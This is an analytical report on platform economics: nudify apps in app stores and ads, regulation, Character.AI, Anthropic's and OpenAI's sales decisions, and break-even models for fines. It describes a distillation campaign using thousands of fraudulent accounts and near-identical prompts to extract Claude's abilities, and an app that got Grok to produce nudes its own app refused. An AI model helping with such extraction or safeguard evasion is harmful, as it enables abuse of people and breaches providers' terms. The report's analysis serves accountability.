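The broader searches found much bigger apps. Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026) names CapCut and Picsart, two popular general-purpose editors, among the 135 apps. The average app in the October list had earned about $29 million, compared with about $1.8 million in the January list.

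Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) points out that the $3.9 billion is the apps' own revenue from all their features. Sherman, who directs campaigns at the advocacy group UltraViolet, instead describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps "such as Grok". The stores take a commission of at most 30%, so they would have made no more than about $1.2 billion, much of it from ordinary photo and video editing. Grok is also a doubtful example, because the project left it out of its April count after the app refused to undress the test pictures.

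The earlier totals of around $120 million are closer to the size of the nudify business in the app stores, although they also include apps with innocent uses. Based on the April total, Apple and Google would have earned at most $37 million between them over the apps' lifetimes, while Apple alone takes in more than $400 billion a year.

The project's definition of a nudify app is also broad. It includes apps that can put a clothed woman in a bikini or lingerie. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the project did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity. Apple disputes the label for conventional editing apps. Its objection to the word is reasonable, but a fake picture of a classmate in lingerie can still humiliate her.

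Academic evidence suggests that the problem doesn't depend on the broad definition. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's app stores and tested 155, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). About 70% of those tested let a user put someone's face on a nude image without any technical safeguard. None openly advertised itself as a nudify app.

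### How the apps pass review

Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit these apps. Developers get past the rules partly because the stores rely on developers' own answers to set age ratings. Képernyőidő reports that an app called FaceSwap, which Apple's store listed as suitable for four-year-olds, produced a full nude from a simple text request. Its developer later tightened the filter and asked for a higher age rating.

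Other apps show the forbidden feature only to subscribers, or add it in an update after the store has approved the app. The stores' parental controls don't help much if the rating is wrong. In October, with the controls switched on, the project's account for a 13-year-old boy could reach 24 of the apps on Apple's store and 51 on Google's. A tester acting as the parent approved each download because the store rated the app as suitable.

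The stores have also promoted nudify apps. In April, an ad for one was the top result in three of the project's searches on Apple's store. Google showed a carousel of sponsored apps that included Magic AI, which offered paying subscribers a template called "AI remove clothes". Apple's autocomplete suggestions led the testers to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led them to two more.

### What the removals achieved

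Apple and Google removed most of these apps only after outsiders contacted them. In January Google told CNBC it had suspended several apps, and hours later it had removed 31. The stores may be less than vigilant because, until a journalist called, leaving the apps up had almost no consequences for them. That seems likelier than the project's suggestion that commission and advertising income may be the reason, since the sums look too small, at least for the apps that exist mainly to undress people.

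The stores could have made their own list of offenders cheaply, without needing one from journalists. In April the project's main searches produced 95 results to test. At half an hour each and $20 an hour, testing them would have cost about $950. Apps that hide their tools until after installation cost more to find, but many of the apps in these tests appeared under obvious search terms.

Pressure changed some general-purpose apps. In January the video maker DreamFace produced a clip of a woman dancing topless, and RemakeFace put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. By April both blocked nudity but still produced bikini pictures. The Polish developer of an app for trying on clothes released a stricter Android version on the day it replied to the project. Unlike a site devoted to fake nudes, these companies could add a filter and keep most of their customers.

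An AI company's own safeguards can fail to cover its customers' products. For example, Uncensored AI, an app that used xAI's Grok to generate pictures, undressed a test figure from the waist up, although the Grok app itself had refused such requests. Uncensored AI's developer said he hadn't known that Grok could produce such content, and he tightened the settings. The app then took a blander name and kept using Grok. xAI and SpaceX did not respond to the project.

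Removing an app from a store also does not delete it from phones that already have it. All the apps that the stores had removed by September 28 still worked on the project's test phones, so the removals had cut off only new customers.

On October 16, three days after the project asked it for comment, Apple added to its guidelines an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. It also tightened its rule against hidden features. Sherman calls the change "empty talk" because Apple's policies already prohibited such apps. The change may still make enforcement easier, since a reviewer who finds a concealed tool no longer has to argue about what the app is for.

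Two weeks later, news reports on a WIRED investigation described a network of over 400 apps and websites that look like ordinary tools until someone installs them. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). Apple removed 19 apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (AppleInsider, 2026). Apple had not found these apps first under the new guideline, though it had had only two weeks to check the whole store.

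### Advertising on Meta

Meta has sold advertising to nudify services despite its own ban. In 2025 Meta sued the developer of one service, Crush AI, after more than 8,000 ads for it appeared on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks. Ads for nudify tools continued after the lawsuit, and Indicator counted at least 9,156 for 11 tools in the weeks after September 10 that year, bringing its 2025 total to more than 25,000.

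In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of ads for nudify apps carried the name of GatherOne, one of Meta's key advertising partners in China. If GatherOne had the same protected status as Meta's largest Chinese agencies, those ads could have stayed up even after Meta's software flagged them.

Three US senators wrote to Meta, Apple and Google in November 2026 about nudify apps and the ads for them. They questioned whether Apple's and Google's app stores can identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them. A customer may see an ad on Instagram, download the app from Apple and pay through Apple's system. Several suppliers can therefore earn money from the same fake nude while each leaves enforcement to the others.

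### San Francisco's letters

San Francisco tried to directly raise the cost that app stores bear for carrying these apps. In July 2026 its city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, accusing the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography. He told them to stop processing the developers' payments and to check regularly for replacement apps. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply, or the city could seek at least $25,000 per violation.

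Google removed all five apps on its list. Apple removed three of the eight on its list, began closing those developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal. Both companies acted quickly on the named apps, but the October tests found many others.

As in the states' suits against Meta and xAI, the possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose an app will earn a store another $15,000 in commission, a wrongful removal costs $5,000 in goodwill, and the city has a 10% chance of winning. If the app counts as one violation, the store's expected penalty is $2,500, so it does better to keep the app. If a court counts 100 fake nudes separately, the expected penalty is $250,000, and the store does better to remove the app once it is 8% sure that it is a nudify app.

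### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, covers the images rather than the tools that make them. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing non-consensual intimate images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them when a victim asks.

The Act helps victims whose pictures are already circulating, and the risk of prosecution may deter some customers. But it doesn't ban selling a tool that makes the pictures, and it places no duty on the tool's host or app store. Visits to Indicator's ten top nudify sites were 4% higher in October 2025, five months after the signing, than six months earlier. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two websites that it accused of publishing hundreds of thousands of deepfake nudes of famous women, but closing those sites leaves the tools available.

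### The European ban

The European Union has banned nudify tools since December 2, 2026, through an amendment to its AI Act. According to Faisal (2026), *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, companies may not sell, supply or use an AI system that produces lifelike pictures, video or sound showing a recognizable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in a sexual act, without their explicit and informed consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material.

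The ban allows general image generators with adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, even if someone might misuse them (Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026)). The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). An app that only puts people in bikinis would probably fall outside the ban under the wording that Faisal gives, although the Tech Transparency Project would count it as a nudify app.

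The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. At the audit's upper estimate of income, the average nudify site could owe about $30,000, less than a month's revenue. A large company with a general image tool could owe hundreds of millions, but it can avoid the fine by adding safeguards, without closing. The fines therefore put the most pressure on companies that could comply fairly cheaply.

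Enforcing the ban against dedicated sites will depend on authorities taking them down or suppliers dropping them. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The figures come from research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The only site that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but most of the sites had not closed in anticipation of the ban.

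The Commission also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudify tools. Much of the work may fall to Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban began.

### Traffic before and after

Estimates of the sites' traffic cover almost three years, but they count different sets of sites.

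| Period | Sites | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 16 sites that San Francisco sued | about 33 million |
| First half of 2025 | 85 sites in the Indicator audit | about 18.5 million |
| October 2025 | Ten top sites that Indicator tracks | over 10 million |
| October 2026 | Ten leading sites in Agora's research | over 38 million |

The fall between the first two rows could reflect San Francisco's lawsuit or different ways of estimating visits. The last two rows are the most comparable, and they suggest that traffic to the leading sites more than tripled in a year. Some of that rise may come from the choice of sites, since any list of current leaders favors those that have recently grown. Clothoff's main domain allows a more direct comparison over a shorter period. It had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May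 2025.

No traffic figures yet cover the period under the European ban. About six million of the ten sites' 38 million visits in October 2026 came from the EU, so the sites would keep roughly 84% of their traffic even if all EU visits stopped.

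## AI companies that gave up users or sales

Unlike nudify sites, most AI companies could survive losing the customers who break their rules. Three have turned away users or sales they could have kept: Character.AI closed its main product to minors, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, and OpenAI shelved a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. Anthropic and its rivals have also acted against customers who use a model's answers to train a competing model.

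### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). In the meantime, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower gradually. It promised teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force since November 25.

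The ban followed a year of lawsuits. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI for wrongful death. The same day, the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes a growing number of suits by families over the next year. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

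Most of these teenagers had broken no rule by chatting, and the harm fell mainly on them. Any minor who gets past the age check now violates Character.AI's policy, so the share of its users who are violators probably rose when the ban took effect.

It is hard to say how many users Character.AI gave up, partly because the company had no reliable count. While it was still preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, reported that users entered their own date of birth without verification and that most features were free. A count of minors based on declared ages would therefore miss every child who claimed to be an adult. The company probably lost a smaller share of its revenue than of its users, since few teenagers need to pay for a service that is mostly free.

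To enforce the ban, Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age from their interactions and other data, and combines it with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). The identity check matters because the estimate will often be wrong. If one user in ten is a minor, and the model flags 80% of minors and 5% of adults, then for every 1,000 users it flags 80 minors and 45 adults and misses 20 minors. More than a third of the flagged users are adults, and the identity check lets them back in.

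Character.AI could presumably have estimated its users' ages before the lawsuits, since it already had their conversations. The lawsuits raised the cost it could expect to bear for serving minors. If one minor in 200,000 came to harm that led to a $10 million judgment, the expected cost would be $50 per minor. That is far more than a free user is worth to the company, and about five months' income from a subscriber paying $10 a month. Gambling losses seldom lead to claims as large as $10 million.

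A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can switch to a general chatbot or a companion app with weaker checks. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else", which would reduce this switching if rivals followed. Measuring the switching would require tracking the same teenagers across services, as Brown and colleagues did with adults on pornography sites.

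### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to sell its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude any customer more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it doesn't serve. RTÉ reports that the terms apply wherever the customer operates. The Decoder reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that might be affected.

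Anthropic's block on sales to Chinese firms was new because it restricted customers based on their ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's ChatGPT was already unavailable there.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible loss from the ban in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Announcing a funding round that week, Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. A loss of $200 million would be about 4% of that, and $500 million about 10%. The lower figure is close to the 4.8% that Meta's staff expected to lose at most by verifying every advertiser.

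Anthropic could absorb the loss much more easily because its annualized revenue was rising by roughly $500 million a month, enough to replace $200 million in under two weeks. Meta would have had to explain a much larger shortfall to its shareholders.

Anthropic cited national security as the reason for the rule. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that customers could use Claude to build military tools or train rival models. The rule is broad enough to exclude even a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore that would do none of these things.

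The threshold formula gives a sense of how seriously Anthropic took the danger. If 1% of the excluded customers were dangerous, and goodwill is ignored, then by turning away the whole group Anthropic acted as if each dangerous customer would cost it at least 100 times what a typical customer brings in. No law would have made Anthropic pay for a Chinese military application built on Claude, so the cost it had in mind was something other than legal liability.

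Conviction is one possible reason Anthropic restricted its services for Chinese-owned firms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly advocated technology sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an advanced model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). But a company that fears Chinese competitors also benefits when they lose access to its best models.

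Anthropic may also have hoped the rule would earn it goodwill in Washington, but if so, the protection was limited. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them for all customers until the government lifted the order, according to the summary of Anthropic's share filing in *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026).

### OpenAI's adult mode

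OpenAI gave up potential sales. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December. It missed that date and postponed the launch again in March 2026, saying it had higher priorities, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors.

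OpenAI gave milder explanations for the hold, which had no end date. TechSpot reports that the company said it was refocusing on other products, the reason it had just given for closing its video generator, Sora. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. If OpenAI was short of staff and computing power, adult mode should return when it has more of both, but if it was waiting for evidence, research from OpenAI on explicit chats should appear first.

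Little of OpenAI's existing business depended on its decision about adult mode, since few ChatGPT messages in its 2025 study involved relationships or role play. Adult mode might have brought in new subscribers, but OpenAI had not published a forecast that it would miss without them. xAI, which had far fewer ordinary customers to lose, made the opposite choice with Grok.

Investors reportedly objected even though they would have shared in the profit, presumably because they expected scandals, lawsuits or lost business customers to cost more than erotica would earn. This is the same calculation as in the threshold formula, made before the product existed and before any user depended on it.

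### Customers who copy the model

Some customers buy answers from an AI model to train another model on them, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from using distillation to build competitors, so a customer who does this harms the seller itself.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 more fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba had no comment.

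| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

A single request of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company says it found the campaigns by looking for many near-identical prompts across hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic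 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Little income was at stake. At an illustrative 10 cents an exchange, all 45 million exchanges would have brought in $4.5 million, or about $90 per account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the Chinese firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Such heavy users on a flat fee may cost the seller more in computing than they pay.

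The damage is much larger, though uncertain. The Next Web cites US officials' estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars. Suppose Anthropic's share was $100 million, or about $2,000 for each of the 49,000 accounts. If a wrongful block would cost $50 in goodwill, the company should block an account once the probability of a violation reaches 7%. For an account that might belong to a good business customer, where a wrongful block would cost $2,000 in goodwill, the threshold rises to 52%.

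That may be why Anthropic has also turned to measures short of blocking. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the routes the copiers used most often. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. The three agencies similarly recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then unknowingly pay for worse answers and could not appeal. Anthropic says its methods are meant to leave legitimate customers' experience unchanged, but that is possible only if its detection is accurate.

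### The advisory and China's reply

The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

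The alleged fake accounts would break Anthropic's terms whatever the customer did with the answers, though the Chinese side is right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), shows that some distillation is done openly. In one 2024 paper, university researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

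The claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy is weaker. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, although it may have copied other companies' models more than Anthropic's.

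The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. It says DeepSeek used the data for R1 and V3, and R1 came out in early 2025. Later versions of V3 could have used the newer models, but then the stated period is wrong. The claim about fake accounts has stronger support, since Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google described similar attempts to extract their models' abilities.

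### How enforcement compares

Anthropic's enforcement against copiers looks very different from that in most of the earlier cases. The company linked thousands of accounts to one another, identified the people behind some of them, shared its evidence with competitors and asked the government for penalties. In the earlier cases, Meta's staff proposed closing only the worst of the 800 violating accounts they had found, and Pornhub's owner let flagged videos pile up unreviewed.

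Technical difficulty can't fully explain the contrast, because the same signals would expose many other violators. Scam rings, for example, also share payment cards and coordinate their activity. But copiers are easier to spot than someone who asks a chatbot for one fraudulent email, because they send an enormous number of requests.

Vigorous enforcement also did not stop the copying. Anthropic says that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place, and that one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It alleges that Alibaba ran a campaign after the February report that was larger than the other three combined. Persistent violations are therefore weak evidence that a company isn't trying to stop them. Meta's decision to pause a crackdown that was working in China is much better evidence.

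Companies also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's treatment of copiers with its treatment of other violators, which it hasn't neglected. According to Zhou, its share filing says that in September 2025 it identified a Chinese state-supported group that had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. But the targets included large technology firms, banks and government agencies, which can buy AI or regulate it and so have influence that a pensioner who loses money to a scam email lacks. Anthropic's report on distillation doesn't give its budget for fighting copiers, so outsiders can't compare that budget with spending on ordinary fraud.

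### Why these companies acted

Most of these companies gave up little because violating users were a small share of their business. The copiers' payments were negligible, OpenAI's users sent few messages about role play, and Anthropic could quickly replace the revenue it lost. But a small share doesn't give a company a reason to act, since it could ignore a small group of violators as easily as remove them. The small-share explanation fits Character.AI least, because companion chat was its whole product.

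The wish to keep business customers who want a reliable supplier could explain OpenAI's caution about erotica, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's ownership rule. A bank that uses Claude would hardly have noticed that a Chinese-owned startup used it too, and the excluded firms were themselves business customers.

The threat of lawsuits best explains Character.AI's changes. It changed its product on the day of the first wrongful-death suit, and went much further after a year of further suits. No comparable lawsuits preceded Anthropic's rule, but Anthropic warns in its filing that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, so it may have been acting early on a restriction it expected.

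Anthropic's legal structure is part of the case that it acted out of conviction. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives its directors a legal defense when they turn down revenue, but it doesn't show that they would turn down revenue the company needed. In both of Anthropic's cases, the strict choice also hurt its competitors. A decision that cost Anthropic money and helped its rivals would be better evidence.

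These cases are also a selected group, because Character.AI and Anthropic announced their sacrifices, whereas a company that quietly kept similar customers would have made no news. None of the companies is known to have given up a share of revenue much above Meta's tenth. Anthropic's loss might have come close to that, but the company was growing fivefold in eight months. The cases include no slow-growing company that gave up a fifth of its revenue without a pending lawsuit or a competitor to weaken.

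## Which remedies change the decision

The threshold formula compares r, the margin a company earns on a violator, with D, the part of the harm that the company bears. A company will block more violators if a remedy lowers r, raises D or makes violators easier to identify. Governments have mostly tried to raise D with fines, and recent European laws cap those fines at a percentage of the company's yearly revenue. Under such a cap, how strongly fines deter a company depends on the share of its revenue that comes from violators.

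### The break-even share

Suppose a company has yearly revenue T, a share s of it comes from violators, and the company keeps a margin m on that share. Giving up the violators costs it msT a year. Let k be the turnover cap, the largest fine as a fraction of revenue, and let q be the chance of paying that fine in a given year. Keeping the violators then costs qkT a year on average. Giving them up is cheaper when msT is less than qkT, that is, when

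s < qk/m

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, k is 6%. With a margin of 40%, a company that is certain to pay the maximum fine every year has a break-even share of 15%. If its chance of paying is one in four, the break-even share is 3.75%. Above that level, the company earns more by keeping its violators and paying any fines, so a capped fine is a weaker deterrent when violators account for a larger share of revenue.

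Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's AI Act caps fines at 7% of worldwide turnover for practices it bans outright, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, and at 3% for providers of general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | Cap | Break-even share, certain fine | Break-even share, one-in-four chance |
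|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 15% | 3.75% |
| Online Safety Act | 10% | 25% | 6.25% |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | 7.5% | 1.9% |

The British cap is less severe than it looks because the 10% doesn't apply to all of a company's revenue. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* explains that Ofcom counts only worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. If those parts bring in half of a company's revenue, the cap is 5% of turnover, and the break-even share for a fine that is certain to be imposed falls to 12.5%. According to Pinsent Masons, when Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable, the Act applies the 10% to the group's qualifying revenue, which Ofcom has recommended defining separately.

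The maximum fine for a small company is much higher in Britain than in the EU. For a company with £2 million in yearly revenue, the British maximum of £18 million is nine times that revenue, enough to outweigh any share from violating users if Ofcom can collect it. The AI Act applies the lower of its two limits to small companies, which caps their fines at 7% of turnover or less. That cap covers the ban on nudify tools, one of two prohibitions the EU added to the Act in 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A site that earns all its money from fake nudes is far above the 17.5% break-even share.

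The 7% cap also applies only when the company itself breaks one of the Act's bans. A deployer does not break one merely by having customers who write phishing emails.

### How large and how likely the fines are

At a violating share of 10.1% and a margin of 40%, Meta would need to expect a 67% chance of the maximum fine every year for giving up the revenue to pay off. At its target share of 6% for the end of 2026, it would need to expect a 40% chance.

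Enforcement has been much slower than that. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings in December 2026. If regulators impose a maximum fine once for every three years of conduct, q is a third and the break-even share is 5%.

Actual fines have also been well below the caps. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Its €200 million fine on the shopping site Temu in May 2026 was only the second under the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May. In July it fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million ($629 million), the largest fine so far according to Corder (2026). AliExpress plans to appeal, according to DW. A fine of that size would be about 0.3% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Even if Meta paid it every year, its break-even share would be only about 0.8%.

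These early fines may not be typical, because the Commission treated the law's newness as a mitigating circumstance for AliExpress. If a company ignores an order to fix a breach, the Commission can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day. A company that is certain to pay the full daily rate has a break-even share of 12.5%. These payments are probably a stronger threat than the headline fine, since they continue until the company complies, but they can start only after a final decision.

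### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula leaves out the customers whom violators drive away and the cost of enforcement. Let l be the yearly profit lost with those customers and e the yearly cost of enforcement, both as fractions of revenue. The break-even share becomes (qk + l − e)/m. If the lost profit equals 1% of revenue, the break-even share rises from 3.75% to 6.25%. Enforcement costs lower the share. Meta's staff put the cost of verifying every advertiser at about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue. A company that had to spend that fraction every year, and lost no honest customers to violators, would have a break-even share of 0.75%.

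The right profit margin to use is also hard to determine. Showing one more ad costs Meta almost nothing, which suggests a margin far above 40%. But honest advertisers buy much of the freed space, and in the simplified auction described earlier the effective margin was only a sixth. At that margin, the break-even share is 36% if the fine is certain and 9% if its probability is one in four. The 9% figure is close to Meta's own estimate of its violating share.

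The chance of a fine may rise with the violating share, since regulators notice a bigger problem more easily. Suppose each percentage point of violating revenue adds 10 points to the yearly chance of the maximum fine. At a share of 2%, the company expects to pay 1.2% of revenue in fines and earns 0.8% from violators, so it gives them up, as it would at any share up to 15%. If each point adds only 5 points to the chance, the expected fine at a 2% share is 0.6% of revenue, and the company keeps its violators at any share. Regulators would therefore gain a good deal from being able to measure the share, even without a higher cap.

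### Taking back the revenue

A court can order a company to hand over what it earned from violators, as Virginia and Oregon want in their lawsuits over Grok. Unlike a capped fine, this payment grows with the violating share. If the order covers revenue rather than profit, keeping violators costs the company qsT on average and earns it msT. The share cancels out, so giving up violators pays whenever the chance of surrender, q, is larger than the margin, m. With a 40% margin, a 50% chance deters a company whether its violating share is 1% or 60%, and a 25% chance deters it in neither case. If the law required twice the revenue, any chance above 20% would be enough.

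Making a company surrender only its profit is a much weaker deterrent. The company keeps its gains whenever it isn't caught, so it still comes out ahead on average unless it is certain to be caught.

Surrender also strengthens a capped fine when a court can impose both. The break-even share becomes qk/(m − q). With a 6% cap (k), a 40% margin (m) and a one-in-four chance of being caught (q), it rises from 3.75% to 10%. The effective chance may be higher, because a court can often order a company to surrender several years of revenue at once, so the company has to consider its chance of ever being caught, not just its chance of being caught this year.

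Unlike the British gambling levy, the charge has to apply specifically to revenue from policy violations. A court would therefore have to resolve disputes like the one over Meta's 10.1% estimate before it could set the amount.

### Paying the victims

Damages add the harm done to D, so a company with twice as many violators expects to owe twice as much. Even partial damages could exceed what violators bring in. At a 40% margin, the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from its riskiest ads would yield $2.8 billion in profit. That is under 6% of the more than $50 billion in American losses that Lazarus linked to Meta's platforms. The 6% is rough, because the losses extend beyond advertising while the revenue is worldwide.

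Lawsuits compensate victims slowly and erratically. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that only about half of the compensation awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under a federal vaccine-injury scheme that doesn't rely on lawsuits. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Dismissals weaken deterrence because the company pays the victims nothing, but the lawyers' share of an award doesn't, because the company pays the full sum whoever receives it.

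A reimbursement duty makes a company refund fraud losses directly, without a court case. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money from one British account to another, up to £85,000 a claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose their claim, unless they were vulnerable. In the first months, firms returned more than four-fifths of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the regulator.

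The British rule gives both the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank a reason to stop suspicious payments. But it doesn't charge the platform where the victim saw the advertisement, so the cost to Meta stays the same. Banks complain about this because most of these scams begin online.

The EU's planned payment rules go further. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that an online platform must compensate a payment firm that has refunded a defrauded customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rules have a long transition period, so there are no results yet.

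If liability starts only with a warning, a platform owes nothing for scams that nobody reports. But banks would have a financial reason to report scams in bulk, and an ignored report would become evidence for a claim. Meta's past habit of ignoring most valid user reports could be expensive under such a rule. The Commission has also suggested that Meta and banks exchange warnings about suspected scams in advance, which would give the banks a channel for their reports.

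Meta's own figures suggest that reimbursement would matter more than fines, since its highest estimate of its liability for users' losses was about nine times the fines its staff expected. The new EU rule is narrower than full liability, so it may cost Meta much less.

### Measuring the violating share

Regulators, investors and customers could put more pressure on companies if they knew how much revenue came from violators. Few companies publish anything close to that number. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025, but these describe how a company plans to manage risks, not how much it earns from misuse.

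Publication can put pressure on a company. Lawsuits and a pledge from Meta on advertiser verification followed within months of the leak of its 10.1% estimate. But the leak also gives other companies a reason never to calculate such a number, because theirs could leak too.

A duty to report the violating share could make this worse if companies measure it themselves. For example, two companies might each earn 10% of their revenue from violators. One has good detection software, finds 80% of the violating revenue and reports 8%. The other looks less carefully, finds 20% and reports 2%. If fines or stock prices depend on the reports, the careless company does better. A company could also lower its reported share by permitting more uses.

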